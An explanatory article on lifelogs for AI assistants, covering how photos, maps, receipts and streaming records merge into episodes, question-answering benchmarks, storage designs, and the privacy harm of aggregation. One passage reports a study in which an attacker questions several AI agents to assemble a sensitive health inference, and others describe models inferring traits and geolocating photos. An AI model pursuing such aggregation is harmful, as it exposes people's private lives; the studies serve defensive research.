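# Personal data held for AI assistants: lifelogs, privacy and user-owned data pods

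## What is a lifelog, and why does an AI assistant want one?

A lifelog is a record of a person's experiences that combines data from many devices and services. The data can include photos, map histories, workout logs, shopping receipts, viewing histories and email. Software turns this data into entries called episodes, each with a time and, where known, a place. *TimelineQA* (Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a test of how well software answers questions about lifelogs, gives the example of a set of holiday photos that becomes the single episode "visited Venice for 7 days".

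Some people build lifelogs on purpose. *Lifelogging As An Extreme Form of Personal Information Management* (Tran, Gurrin and Smeaton, 2024) describes the keenest, who wear cameras and heart-rate sensors as they go about the day. Most of the data for a lifelog already exists for everybody else too, because other parties record much of their personal data. Search engines, social networks and streaming services each keep a separate log of what their users do.

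An AI personal assistant is a language-model system that answers and acts for one person, using that person's data and accounts. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of such a system, Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tyre shop and asking Gemini, Google's assistant, for the tyre size of the family minivan. Gemini then suggested tyres based on the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. It also read the licence plate off another photo and helped identify the van's exact trim from Gmail. The links to Photos and Gmail are connectors, which let an assistant read from, or act in, another service such as email or a calendar.

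Assistant memory is the set of facts and summaries about a user that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. Someone who types "remember that I don't eat meat" in March wants no steakhouse suggestions in April. (It does not always work. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the same product, lists among its known faults a steakhouse recommendation a week after the user's correction.)

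Inferred data is information about a person that the person never supplied and that a system derives from other data. In Woodward's example, a parent has hundreds of photos from a golf course. The system may conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent only goes there for their son. Other inferences are more reliable, such as a step count that software derives from a motion sensor.

A personal data store holds one person's data separately from the applications that use it, and that person decides who can access it. A running app and a clinic's app might both read the same heart-rate file from a store that the runner controls, whereas today each would keep its own copy. In Solid, a set of open web specifications begun by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, such a store is called a pod.

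### The memex and MyLifeBits

The idea of a lifelog is older than the personal computer. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), an essay in *The Atlantic* by the head of American wartime research, described an imaginary desk called the memex, "a sort of mechanized private file and library". The desk stored its contents on microfilm, and an owner who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. The owner would buy most of the contents, including books and newspapers, already on microfilm. To add letters, notes and photographs, the owner would place them on a transparent plate on top of the desk and use a lever to photograph them onto the next blank section of film.

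Bush cared most about finding things again. Filing systems put an item in one place under one heading, whereas people recall by association. The memex therefore let its owner view two items side by side and link them permanently by tapping a key. A series of these links made a trail. In Bush's example, the owner is studying why the short Turkish bow seemed to outdo the English longbow in the Crusades, and links an encyclopedia article, a history and a page of handwritten analysis. Years later, when the subject comes up with a friend, the owner photographs the whole trail and gives the copy to the friend, who puts it into a second memex. A company's only role is to sell the film. The owner keeps the record in their own desk and decides when to share part of it.

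Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, tried to build something like it around his own life. Bell and Gemmell (2007) date the start to 1998, when Bell decided to get rid of paper. A personal assistant spent several years scanning his things, including the logos on coffee mugs, but the software of the day could do little with the results. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006), in *MyLifeBits*, describe the first arrangement, more than 30,000 named items in about 1,500 folders, which went "from unwieldy to overwhelming". Its replacement, begun in late 2001, gave the MyLifeBits project its name. It was a single database for mail, contacts, finances, health records, photos and other data that had been kept separate.

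MyLifeBits also recorded things as they happened, including every web page Bell visited, chats, phone calls, radio and television programmes, keystrokes, mouse clicks and GPS positions. By November 2005 the store held 245,371 items in 107.6 gigabytes. Microsoft presents the project as both an experiment in lifetime storage and software research. Bell and Gemmell judged the software to be the bigger challenge.

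The team's most important lesson for today's assistants is that different kinds of data are more useful together. Someone who remembers nothing else about a document may still recall reading it on a visit to Boston. If location and computer activity are in the same database, that person can find the date of the visit in the GPS log and see which files were open that day. Neither log alone would be enough to find the document. Gemmell and colleagues wrote that they never regretted capturing something and often regretted not capturing more. They built the system and were describing an unusually willing user, so this is weak evidence of what other people would want, but combining logs in this way would work on anyone's data.

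Beyond search, Bell and Gemmell ultimately wanted a machine that could act like a personal assistant and anticipate its user's needs. They expected AI software to do better with a lot of personal data than with a few data points. They had begun work on software that could sort files by content, but admitted they had much left to do.

### Why a language model needs the record

Language models supply much of what Bell lacked, namely software that can read large amounts of unsorted text and pictures and answer in plain words. A model learns from a huge body of text during training, and its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) then stay fixed while people use it. The parameters hold almost nothing about most private individuals, so facts about them have to come from elsewhere. The model computes an answer from its parameters and whatever the surrounding software gives it: the question,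 the conversation so far, and anything the software has fetched. Assistant memory typically works this way too. The software saves the line about not eating meat and inserts it into later conversations, but the model is the same one that serves every other customer.

Venkatachary's main example is a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. Without personal data, a model needs the user to supply the city, and can then return the best-rated restaurants there, much the same list it would give anyone. If the user's accounts are connected, the software first finds the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time in recent email. It then looks up the user's saved places and past restaurant reservations, which suggest what the user likes, and sends all this to the model with the request. Suppose the hotel is in the old town of Lisbon, the flight lands at nine in the evening,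 and the past reservations are mostly for fish restaurants. The list can then start with a fish restaurant around the corner from the hotel that still seats people at half past ten.

The gain is clear in a case like this, but it is harder to judge across ordinary requests, since both descriptions come from Google, which sells the product, and neither measures the gain. More data also brings new errors. Venkatachary lists faults such as treating a confirmation email as proof that the user attended something, when the user had cancelled, and suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner from whom the user has separated.

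The data is also far too large for the model to take in at once. In January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Bell's archive makes this plausible, since its scanned and PDF documents alone came to about 250,000 pages. At roughly 400 tokens a page, that is 100 million tokens, a hundred times the limit, without counting emails or photos. The software therefore has to select what to give the model. In a process Google calls "context packing", the system searches the connected accounts, extracts the pieces relevant to the request, and puts them into the model's working memory.

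An assistant may use only a dozen facts to answer a question about restaurants, but to find them it must be able to search everything that might contain them. This creates a privacy problem, because the inbox that holds a hotel booking can also hold medical letters.

### Who holds the record now

Tan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, define a lifelog as a private and secure database "completely under the control of the user", who alone decides whether and when to share a fragment of it. The user might, for instance, show an assistant some past meals while choosing from a menu. This control is part of their definition, but their experiments didn't test it, because they used generated lifelogs of imaginary people. Alon Halevy, one of these researchers, went further in *Facebook AI director Alon Halevy envisions your personal data timeline*, a statement of hopes for 2023. Speaking personally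 and not for Meta, Halevy argued that no single company has all of a person's data or the trust to store it, so personal timelines should come out of a community effort, with shared protocols, encrypted storage and secure processing.

The makers of the popular assistants, by contrast, mostly build the record on their own servers, and Google builds its record largely from data it already had. Woodward considers this an advantage because users' photos and emails are already at Google, so users don't have to send anything sensitive elsewhere. The argument has some merit, since each additional company that receives a copy could also lose it.

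OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and announces agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, of more than a billion monthly users. These totals cover use of any kind and do not show how many people have connected their records. That number is presumably a good deal smaller, because at the January launch Google left the connections off by default and offered them first to paying subscribers in the United States.

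The older tradition was not as committed to people holding their own records as the memex suggests. MyLifeBits was stored on Bell's notebook computer and an assistant's desktop PC, with backups on and off the premises. But keeping one's own record is risky. When a hard drive failed and one of the researchers lost four months of saved web pages, the team called it "a severe emotional blow". Bell and Gemmell thought that such archives would most likely end up on a home server, but in the same article they imagined a company named LifeBits, Inc. hosting a family's archive, backing it up and copying it to several locations in case of disaster.

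### Storage, access and use

That imaginary family helps distinguish three questions that people often treat as one: where the data is stored, who may read it, and who decides what happens to it afterwards.

Where a lifelog is stored matters legally. Bell and Gemmell expected courts to treat digital memories as available evidence in a way that memories in the head are not. They therefore describe a family that can keep risky material in an offshore account, a "Swiss data bank", beyond the reach of American courts.

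Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, so a company can store data without having access to it. The children in the story encrypt their recordings, though LifeBits, Inc. runs the server. But the service will let the parents in during an emergency, so someone besides the child must be able to unlock the files. The person the data describes may also find it harder to access than the company does. Tran and colleagues point out that people can request their own logs from internet services, but that the services do not make it easy and typically send a spreadsheet file that people have to process on their own.

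A Gemini user chooses which apps to connect, but Google's policy determines how their data is used. According to Google, its models do not train directly on the Gmail inbox or the photo library. Woodward writes that they do train on things like prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Venkatachary also lists the summaries, excerpts and inferences that help to answer a prompt. By that account, a road-trip photo stays out of training, but a sentence that the system derived from it, such as "the family drives to Oklahoma", could be included after filtering.

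An employer can also control some of the data in a lifelog. In Bell and Gemmell's story, some of the parents' memories fall under employment contracts that make job-related data the employer's property. A parent who leaves the job may have to delete that data from the family's copy, a "partial lobotomy". Until then, the parent can store and read the data, but the employer has final control over it.

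Someone who moves every photo to a computer at home and then connects an online assistant has changed little except where the photos are stored. The assistant still reads them and sends copies of what it reads to its maker's servers. Even the memex had this problem. Its owner controlled the desk and chose who received the trail about Turkish bows, but Bush described no way for the owner to get the copy back once the friend had linked it into a second memex.

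## How are photos, maps, health, shopping and streaming data combined?

Each service records only part of an evening, so software that builds a lifelog has to work out which records belong together. Suppose that on Saturday 14 March 2026 Ines, who lives in Ghent, buys a Thai takeaway, walks to her sister Marta's flat, eats with her and stays for a film. Marta lives above a wine bar. Five invented records cover the evening:

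| Record | What the service stores | Time in Ghent |
|---|---|---|
| Card receipt | €31.40 to Baan Thai, paid Saturday 19:12, booked Monday 16 March | 19:12 |
| Watch reading | 1,600 steps, 18:14 to 18:29 UTC | 19:14 to 19:29 |
| Map visit | Wine bar, 18:31 to 21:20 UTC | 19:31 to 22:20 |
| Photo | Coordinates, 19:48, no time zone | 19:48 |
| Streamed film | Ines's account, 19:05 to 20:52 UTC, no location | 20:05 to 21:52 |

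### From five records to one episode

The software first imports the records and puts them into a common format. *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) describes a system called ReQAP that treats every record as an event made of keys and values, so a receipt becomes a merchant, an amount and a time. Some records need little more work. Tan and colleagues point out that a purchase or a streamed film is already an episode, whereas software has to infer a meal with family from several records.

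The next step is to align times and places. In March, Ghent is an hour ahead of UTC, the international reference time. If the software read the map's UTC times as local, Ines would appear to reach the flat at 18:31, before she had bought the food. If it used the bank's booking date, she would appear to buy the food on Monday. A phone records its location as a long series of points. Tran and colleagues describe systems that group nearby points into a "stay point" and then infer what kind of place it is, in one case from Foursquare's crowdsourced location data. For Ines, such a lookup returns the wine bar.

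The software then uses the photo to help match people and places across the records. In *Computer Vision for Lifelogging*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe how software can interpret a single photo. It takes the date, time and coordinates that the camera saved, looks up the coordinates in an index of place names, adds facts from sources such as Wikipedia, and compares any face with those of the user's friends. In their example, the software finds that the photo shows one person outdoors in sunny weather at a ski resort in Auron, southern France, 1,622 metres up, at about 2 pm on 22 February 2007. Ines's photo shows takeaway boxes on a kitchen table and a face that the software matches to Marta. Ines's address book lists Marta as her sister, with an address at the same spot as the wine bar, so Marta's flat is now a better match than the bar.

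To infer an episode, the software needs rules for which records to merge. ReQAP combines events that overlap in time into one event that keeps all their keys and values and covers both timespans. Without such a rule, a calendar entry and an email about the same meeting would count as two meetings. For Ines, the rule merges the map visit, the photo and the film. The payment and the walk were over before she arrived, so they need a looser rule, perhaps one that joins a walk to a stay that begins two minutes later and a food purchase to a meal within the hour. The result is one episode, "dinner with sister", from 19:12 to 22:20 at Marta's flat, with a €31.40 Thai takeaway and a film.

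If the sisters had only talked after dinner, and Ines's partner had streamed the film at home on her account, all five records and the resulting episode would be the same. The lifelog would wrongly record that Ines watched the film with her sister, and an assistant might suggest the sequel for their next evening. Without the photo, the software would probably have accepted the wine bar and recorded almost three hours of drinking.

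Such mistakes can spread, because software that infers habits will use the false episode as evidence. Software can also infer too much from a true episode. Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* that an assistant should not conclude from one case of heartburn after a Thai meal that its user should always avoid Thai food. A careful system would mark the film as uncertain and keep the original records, so that it could redo the merge if Ines made a correction.

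Episodes can also sit inside longer ones. If Ines spent that weekend helping Marta paint the flat, the dinner belongs inside the weekend, next to Sunday's trip to the paint shop. The software can then answer "what did we eat the weekend we painted?", although none of the five records mentions paint. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises a year of a person's life as a tree of this kind, with themes that can run across several months at the top and events shorter than a day further down. However, *LifeBench* uses invented people and generates each life from the top of the tree down. Software working from a real person's records has only scattered traces of the lowest level and has to infer everything above them.

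Finally, the software indexes the episodes. An index of times, places and people supports exact filters, such as every Saturday at Marta's. Many systems also compute embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A search for "noodles" can then find the photo even though nobody tagged it with that word. Health data is often left out of this step. Tran and colleagues looked at systems from the Lifelog Search Challenge, a yearly timed contest to find moments in a real lifelog. They found that few used readings from body sensors, which were noisy and had no standard format.

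### TimelineQA

Early tests of question answering over personal records were narrow. MemexQA drew on the photos of 101 real users but asked only for facts from a single album, according to *Life-Bench* (2026), a more recent test on photo histories. TimelineQA, published by Tan and colleagues in 2023, covered far more of a person's life. To find out what people would ask, the team collected about 600 questions that seven contributors wrote for their own potential lifelogs, and sorted them into 13 topics, including travel, pets and managing money.

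Most were atomic questions, which need only one episode to answer, such as who a daughter's first-grade teacher was. A multi-hop question needs several episodes. To list the places someone visited while their mother was in Seattle, the software must find the dates of the mother's stay and then look up where the person went during that time. Aggregate questions ask for a count, a sum or an average, such as the number of dentist visits this year. Temporal questions concern dates, durations or order ("Did I go to Spain before Italy?") and can be atomic or complex.

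To create each imaginary person's lifelog, a generator picks an age from 18 to 75, adds a family, a career and hobbies, and fills in the years with episodes from weddings to breakfasts. A typical entry reads "I had lunch. I ate sushi." Since the generator also creates the questions, it knows the right answers. A sparse lifelog has about 15,000 entries on average and a dense one about 79,000. (The paper's text gives 15 to 78 million for a typical lifelog, but according to its own dataset table those are totals for a thousand lifelogs.)

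After training on such lifelogs, the best system found the episode by itself and gave exactly the right answer to 82.6% of atomic questions, which are simple lookups. On complex questions, the best system scored 59.0% when the researchers gave it the right episodes and about 33% when it had to find them. It read the episodes as a table and worked out the answer without running any code. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% with ten episodes or fewer to 4.3% with more than a thousand, partly because the model could take in only 1,024 tokens and the researchers had to cut off about a fifth of the input. The model was also very small by 2026 standards, with 400 million parameters.

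### What has improved since 2023

Finding the right records and matching them across sources is still difficult. Models now read the right records well when given them, and counting is no longer difficult for software.

Counting improved because systems now use ordinary code to do it. Christmann and Weikum's system, ReQAP, breaks a question such as "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?" into smaller steps. It collects every football game from workouts, calendar entries and posts, and every meal the user mentioned in any source. A small language model then fills in missing details, such as the cuisine of a meal, which it might infer from an email about a pizza oven. Code keeps the Italian meals, pairs them with the games that came before them, and counts the pairs, which is as easy for a thousand pairs as for ten.

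Christmann and Weikum tested this on six fictional people with about 45,000 events each. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, ReQAP got 38.6% of the answers exactly right. The same model scored 31.9% when it wrote a single database query instead, and 14.9% when it read retrieved text and answered directly. Allowing numbers to be off by up to 10% raised ReQAP's score to 52%. A total is wrong if the search misses even one football game. Among 50 wrong answers, half came from a bad plan and the rest from records that the software had wrongly picked or misread, so arithmetic did not cause the low scores.

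The researchers also had 20 students run ReQAP on their own data, exported from services such as Apple, Netflix and Spotify. The students judged about 28% of the answers to their own questions fully correct and 41% almost correct. The software ran offline on their laptops. A model with one billion parameters had done nearly as well as GPT-4o in the main test (38.0%). So a system of this kind doesn't need a large company's servers, but its totals still need checking.

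Cheng and colleagues conclude that linking memories across sources is still a significant challenge for assistants with long-term memory. They tested memory systems on a simulated year of phone and health data for ten people, including messages, calendar entries, photos and irrelevant material such as advertisements. The best system, MemOS, scored 55.2%. Hindsight, which scores around 90% on chat-only tests, scored 41.0%. One question was which cat-themed activity a parent and child did right after a neighbour came to say thank you. They had watched cat videos and made fabric kitten pendants, but Hindsight chose an unrelated visit from a different month. People mostly state facts outright in chats, whereas software has to piece them together from phone data.

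The repetitiveness of everyday life makes this worse. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* that "had dinner with family" can occur hundreds of times in a year. A search by meaning alone cannot tell these dinners apart. Their system, TIDER, first predicts the dates a question refers to. It then scores each record by its similarity to the question, adds 0.3 if the record falls within those dates, and multiplies the result by a factor that penalizes distance from them. This factor is 1 up to 14 days outside the dates, then drops by 0.05 a day to a minimum of 0.3.

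Suppose someone asks what Ines ate at Marta's in mid-March. The dinner on 14 March has a similarity of 0.7 and a final score of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. A dinner in January, which Ines described in words closer to the question, has a similarity of 0.8 but a final score of only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Without the dates, the January dinner would have ranked first.

TIDER correctly answered 61.5% of questions about two of the LifeBench people, compared with 47.3% for MemOS. The same answering model scored 83.3% when given the right records, so most of TIDER's remaining errors come from the search. Giving the search the exact dates added only 1.7 points, because it still has to pick the right records from within the right week.

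Results on real data are similar. *According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on about four years of emails, photos and videos, using more than a thousand questions written by people. A standard retrieval system with a small open model scored 51.0%, and no system tested reached 20% on a set of harder questions, which need about six records each. When given the right records, rather than having to find them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.0% on the main set and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.7% on the hard one. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from records that contradict each other. For example, to add up the hotel costs for a trip, the software has to notice when the final invoice differs from the booking email, and use the invoice. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

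*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models differently, on whether they can infer preferences that people never stated. For the benchmark, 42 people kept daily logs for four to six weeks and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about themselves. The researchers then asked 54 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, to predict the answers. From the full log, the best model got 55.0% right, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four options. It got 73.2% when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. About half the events in each log were synthetic additions, some of them planted as clues, so purely real logs might well be harder. An assistant with this level of accuracy would fill a lifelog with many false statements if it stored each inference as a fact.

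### Databases, text memories and live queries

Suppose Ines notices that her record includes the film she never watched. How easily she can trace and remove the mistake depends on how the system stores that record.

A structured database stores each episode in fixed fields such as time, place and people. A personal knowledge graph stores this information in the form of links between things, such as the links showing that Marta is Ines's sister and attended the dinner. If the graph also records that Marta has a son, software can work out that Ines has a nephew. Bonatti and colleagues favour graphs partly because users can attach rules to them about who may use which data, and software can check those rules automatically.

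The evidence for storing data in fixed fields is fairly good. Mei and colleagues stored the same information as fields and as descriptive sentences, and their standard system scored 51.0% with fields and 42.0% with sentences. Adding more links isn't always worth it. In their tests, a memory system called A-Mem scored slightly lower with model-inferred links between memories than without them (44.8% against 46.1%), and preparing the data took about ten times as long. A small graph limited to people, sources and times can still help. In *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), such a graph improved retrieval accuracy by 13 percentage points over similarity search alone.

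In a database or graph, deletion works well if the system saves the source of every value. Ines can then delete the film record, and the software removes the film from the dinner but keeps the takeaway. If the system saved only the merged episode, the film would stay in it after she deleted the original record. Saved sources also let her trace an answer back to the underlying records. *The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (Christmann, 2025) demonstrates an interface that does this by showing how each step of a calculation produced its result. Tracing gets harder when an assistant mixes personal records with web pages and a model's own inferences, and Bonatti and colleagues list it among the problems that still need research.

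Text memories are easier to set up. A model writes a sentence such as "Ines had Thai food at her sister's and watched a film", and the software later retrieves the sentences closest in meaning to a question. This works for any source and doesn't require agreed fields, and Ines can read the sentence and delete it herself. But one sentence may draw on all five records, and a summary of her March may repeat it, so the film could remain in both after she clears her streaming history. Some systems, including A-Mem, also let a model revise old memories when new ones arrive, and the original wording is lost unless they keep earlier versions. To delete a record completely, the software would have to find and rewrite every text that used it. To trace an answer, it would need to have saved the sources with each sentence, and Ines would still have to check whether those sources support what the model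 wrote.

With live queries, records stay with each service instead of being copied to a central store, and the assistant searches them when the user asks a question. *SPIEval* (2026) tests phone assistants that work this way, giving them a search tool for each of ten apps and another that covers the whole phone. Many records are only partly filled in, so the assistant may need to combine details from several apps. *MyPCBench* (2026) sets similar tasks on a computer with a user's bank, calendar, email and travel data. Its rationale is that an assistant that can order food should also be able to find out where its user orders every Friday.

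Live queries make it easy to trace an answer, because the assistant can link to the receipt or photo it came from. They also simplify deletion, since once Ines removes the film from her streaming history, the next search will not find it. But the software has to match the records again for every question, so it might attach the film to the dinner one day and leave it out the next. To count ten years of dinners, it would have to fetch ten years of records from every service. Christmann and Weikum would have preferred live queries to data exports for privacy, but in 2025 they considered live queries unrealistic on phones.

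Even this design usually keeps some personal data in one place. The assistants in *SPIEval* receive a profile that lists the user's relatives, phone number and payment account, because they need it to tell who "my dad" is. An assistant's answers may also remain in its conversation history or memory, so the film could still be there after Ines deleted it at the source. She also can't clear every source herself. She can disconnect her bank from the assistant, but the bank will still have a record of the payment to Baan Thai.

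## What does the combined record reveal that its parts do not?

The steps that produced "dinner with sister" can also join records that Ines would rather keep apart. Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a law article that sorts privacy problems into types, calls this "aggregation" and treats it as a harm in its own right. A summary of the article by the campaign group Open Rights Group, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, includes Solove's short version, "The whole becomes greater than the parts." One fact about a person reveals little, but several together can reveal things the person never expected anyone to learn.

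Solove's website, TeachPrivacy, lists aggregation under information processing, separately from collection. A company can therefore cause the harm with data it already holds, without gathering more or showing it to anyone. People mostly decide what to share with one recipient at a time. Ines lets the pharmacist see what she buys and the maker of her watch see how she sleeps, and each decision may be sensible. But nobody asks her about combining the two, and she could hardly judge that in advance, because what the combination reveals depends partly on records that don't exist yet.

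### Four weak signals

Suppose that over six weeks Ines's lifelog gains four facts. Her map history shows a visit to a building with a dozen medical practices. Her bank lists a €14 payment to a pharmacy. Her watch records one run a week instead of three, and waking at 4 a.m. most mornings. None of these services holds a diagnosis, but software that reads all four facts might infer that Ines may have depression.

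Some invented numbers show how good that guess would be. Take 10,000 people like Ines, of whom 200 have recently started treatment for depression. Of those 200, 80% have visited such a building, 75% have paid a pharmacy, 60% run less and 60% sleep differently. Among the other 9,800, the shares are 20%, 25%, 20% and 20%. If the signals are independent within each group, the software can multiply the shares:

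| Records combined | People with depression | People without | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Clinic visit | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Clinic and pharmacy | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Clinic, pharmacy and fewer runs | 72 | 98 | 42% |
| All four | 43 | 20 | 69% |

A guess that someone has depression would be wrong more than nine times in ten if it used only one of these signals, but it is right about 69% of the time when it uses all four. Even then, it picks out 63 people, 20 of them wrongly, and misses 157 of the 200 who have depression.

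The 69% is also too optimistic, because one cause often produces several signals. Someone who hurts a knee sees a doctor, buys painkillers, stops running and sleeps badly. Suppose 100 of the 9,800 people without depression have a bad knee, and half of those show all four signals. They add 50 false matches to the 19 or so from everyone else, and the chance that the guess is right drops to 38%.

A physiotherapy appointment in Ines's calendar would help distinguish between the two explanations. More data can therefore rule out false guesses as well as produce true ones, which gives an assistant's maker a legitimate reason to ask for access to another account.

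Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of joining with language models. They split invented records among several AI agents so that no agent held anything sensitive. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchases and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

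The researchers tested 119 scenarios, some sensitive and some harmless. When the other agents only reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive scenarios. This is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. When the agents also considered what the questioner might be trying to work out, they blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive queries, but success on the harmless tasks fell from at least 64% to between 53% and 62%. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the same combination of data that exposes John's worry can also help an insurer spot a duplicate claim. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes disclosure by combination as the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

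### What models can infer

Language models can also infer personal traits from a single source. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the standard early experiment, GPT-4 read the online comments of 520 people and guessed traits such as age, income, occupation and location. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall and 86% for location. Human labellers had worked out the correct answers from similar material, so the test covered only traits that a patient person could also find.

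More recent tests use conversations and phone data. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats between a support chatbot and a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, based on a profile from an American health survey, and was told to speak briefly and keep personal details private. Another model read each chat and tried to infer 21 traits, including age, education, occupation and severity of depression. It recovered 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the traits it inferred.

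All but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, which is less surprising given that the simulated users had come to talk about how they felt. Longer chats and more distressed users did not account for most of the exposure, and a short conversation with someone who is mostly fine can also reveal a lot. Real users may be more or less guarded than simulated ones, although the team found a similar overall amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts.

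In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recruited 465 Americans to install an app that uploaded their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. They used two of Meta's Llama models to draw sensitive conclusions from this data, and each participant then rated five of the conclusions. One participant learned that the system had correctly inferred their ADHD and the drug they took for it. Another saw their car insurance policy number.

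Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About 31% were wrong to some degree. A third of the errors the researchers analysed were about income; for example, the system assumed that someone in a wealthy area must be wealthy. In about 12% of these errors, the fact was true of somebody else, such as a husband or daughter. Current systems would probably do better, because the Llama models were already old by publication and a company could analyse far more than ten photos.

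However, this study is weaker evidence about aggregation than it first appears, because it mainly measured what each source reveals alone. The software analysed calendars, contacts, locations and photos separately before picking the most promising conclusions.

A single photo can reveal where it was taken. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos around California, many of them selfies or pictures of homes, and asked models to locate them without location tags, using visual clues such as house numbers and architecture. With three guesses, GPT-5 came within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) for 22% of the photos. California law treats a location that exact as sensitive personal information. The reasoning models tested were on average about twice as likely to get this close as people without special training.

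The best measurement here of what accumulation adds comes from advertisements. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had 435,314 Facebook ads that 891 Australians had seen, together with those people's answers to a questionnaire. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed each person's traits, first from the ads in one browsing session and then from summaries of all their sessions:

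| Trait | Random guess | One session | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two options) | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Preferred party (five options) | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Accuracy for age doubled with a longer record, but predictions of the exact income bracket remained little better than guesses. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the data contains information about the trait. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to the presumption that AI can infer "everything from everything", and the income results support their objection.

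None of these experiments had a model guess the same people's traits from each source separately and then from all of them together, which would be the most direct comparison. The argument that joining different kinds of data has a large effect therefore relies on arithmetic like that in the depression example and on invented records like John's. These make the effect plausible but don't show how large it would be for a real person's lifelog.

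### Breaches and stolen logins

Combining records also means that a single breach can expose all of them. Suppose each of five services has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. If each holds one of Ines's records, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is almost 10%, but the chance that all five leak is about three in a billion. If one company with the same 2% risk holds all five, the chance that they all leak is 2%.

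Either way, one record leaks every ten years on average. A leak of the combined record exposes all five at once, which can be much worse than five separate leaks, as the depression example shows. A big company may have better security than a small app, which would lower the 2% chance of a leak. But the original services usually keep their copies too, so the combined record adds to the existing risks.

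Radway and colleagues recount that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned Gravy Analytics, a data broker, for collecting and selling location data without consent. The data covered roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of location data from the company. It came from thousands of apps, among them Tinder, Candy Crush and several pregnancy trackers, so a single breach exposed locations that people had given to separate apps. Gravy held only location data, whereas a lifelog holds many kinds, so a breached lifelog would expose more about each person, though perhaps about fewer people.

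Someone who stole Ines's assistant password could get at her data without breaching the company, unless a second login check stopped them. Instead of reading through ten years of email, they could ask the assistant for her bank letters or the dates when she will be away.

### The ChatGPT logs

Courts can also demand records from whoever holds them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output in case it was relevant, including private chats and logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. According to TechRound, that duty ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang signed the order confirming this on 9 October. But Willison (2025) notes that logs already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

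The publishers also wanted to read the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI had proposed searching for conversations that involved the publishers instead of producing all the logs (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

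In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked for sanctions (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November they were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

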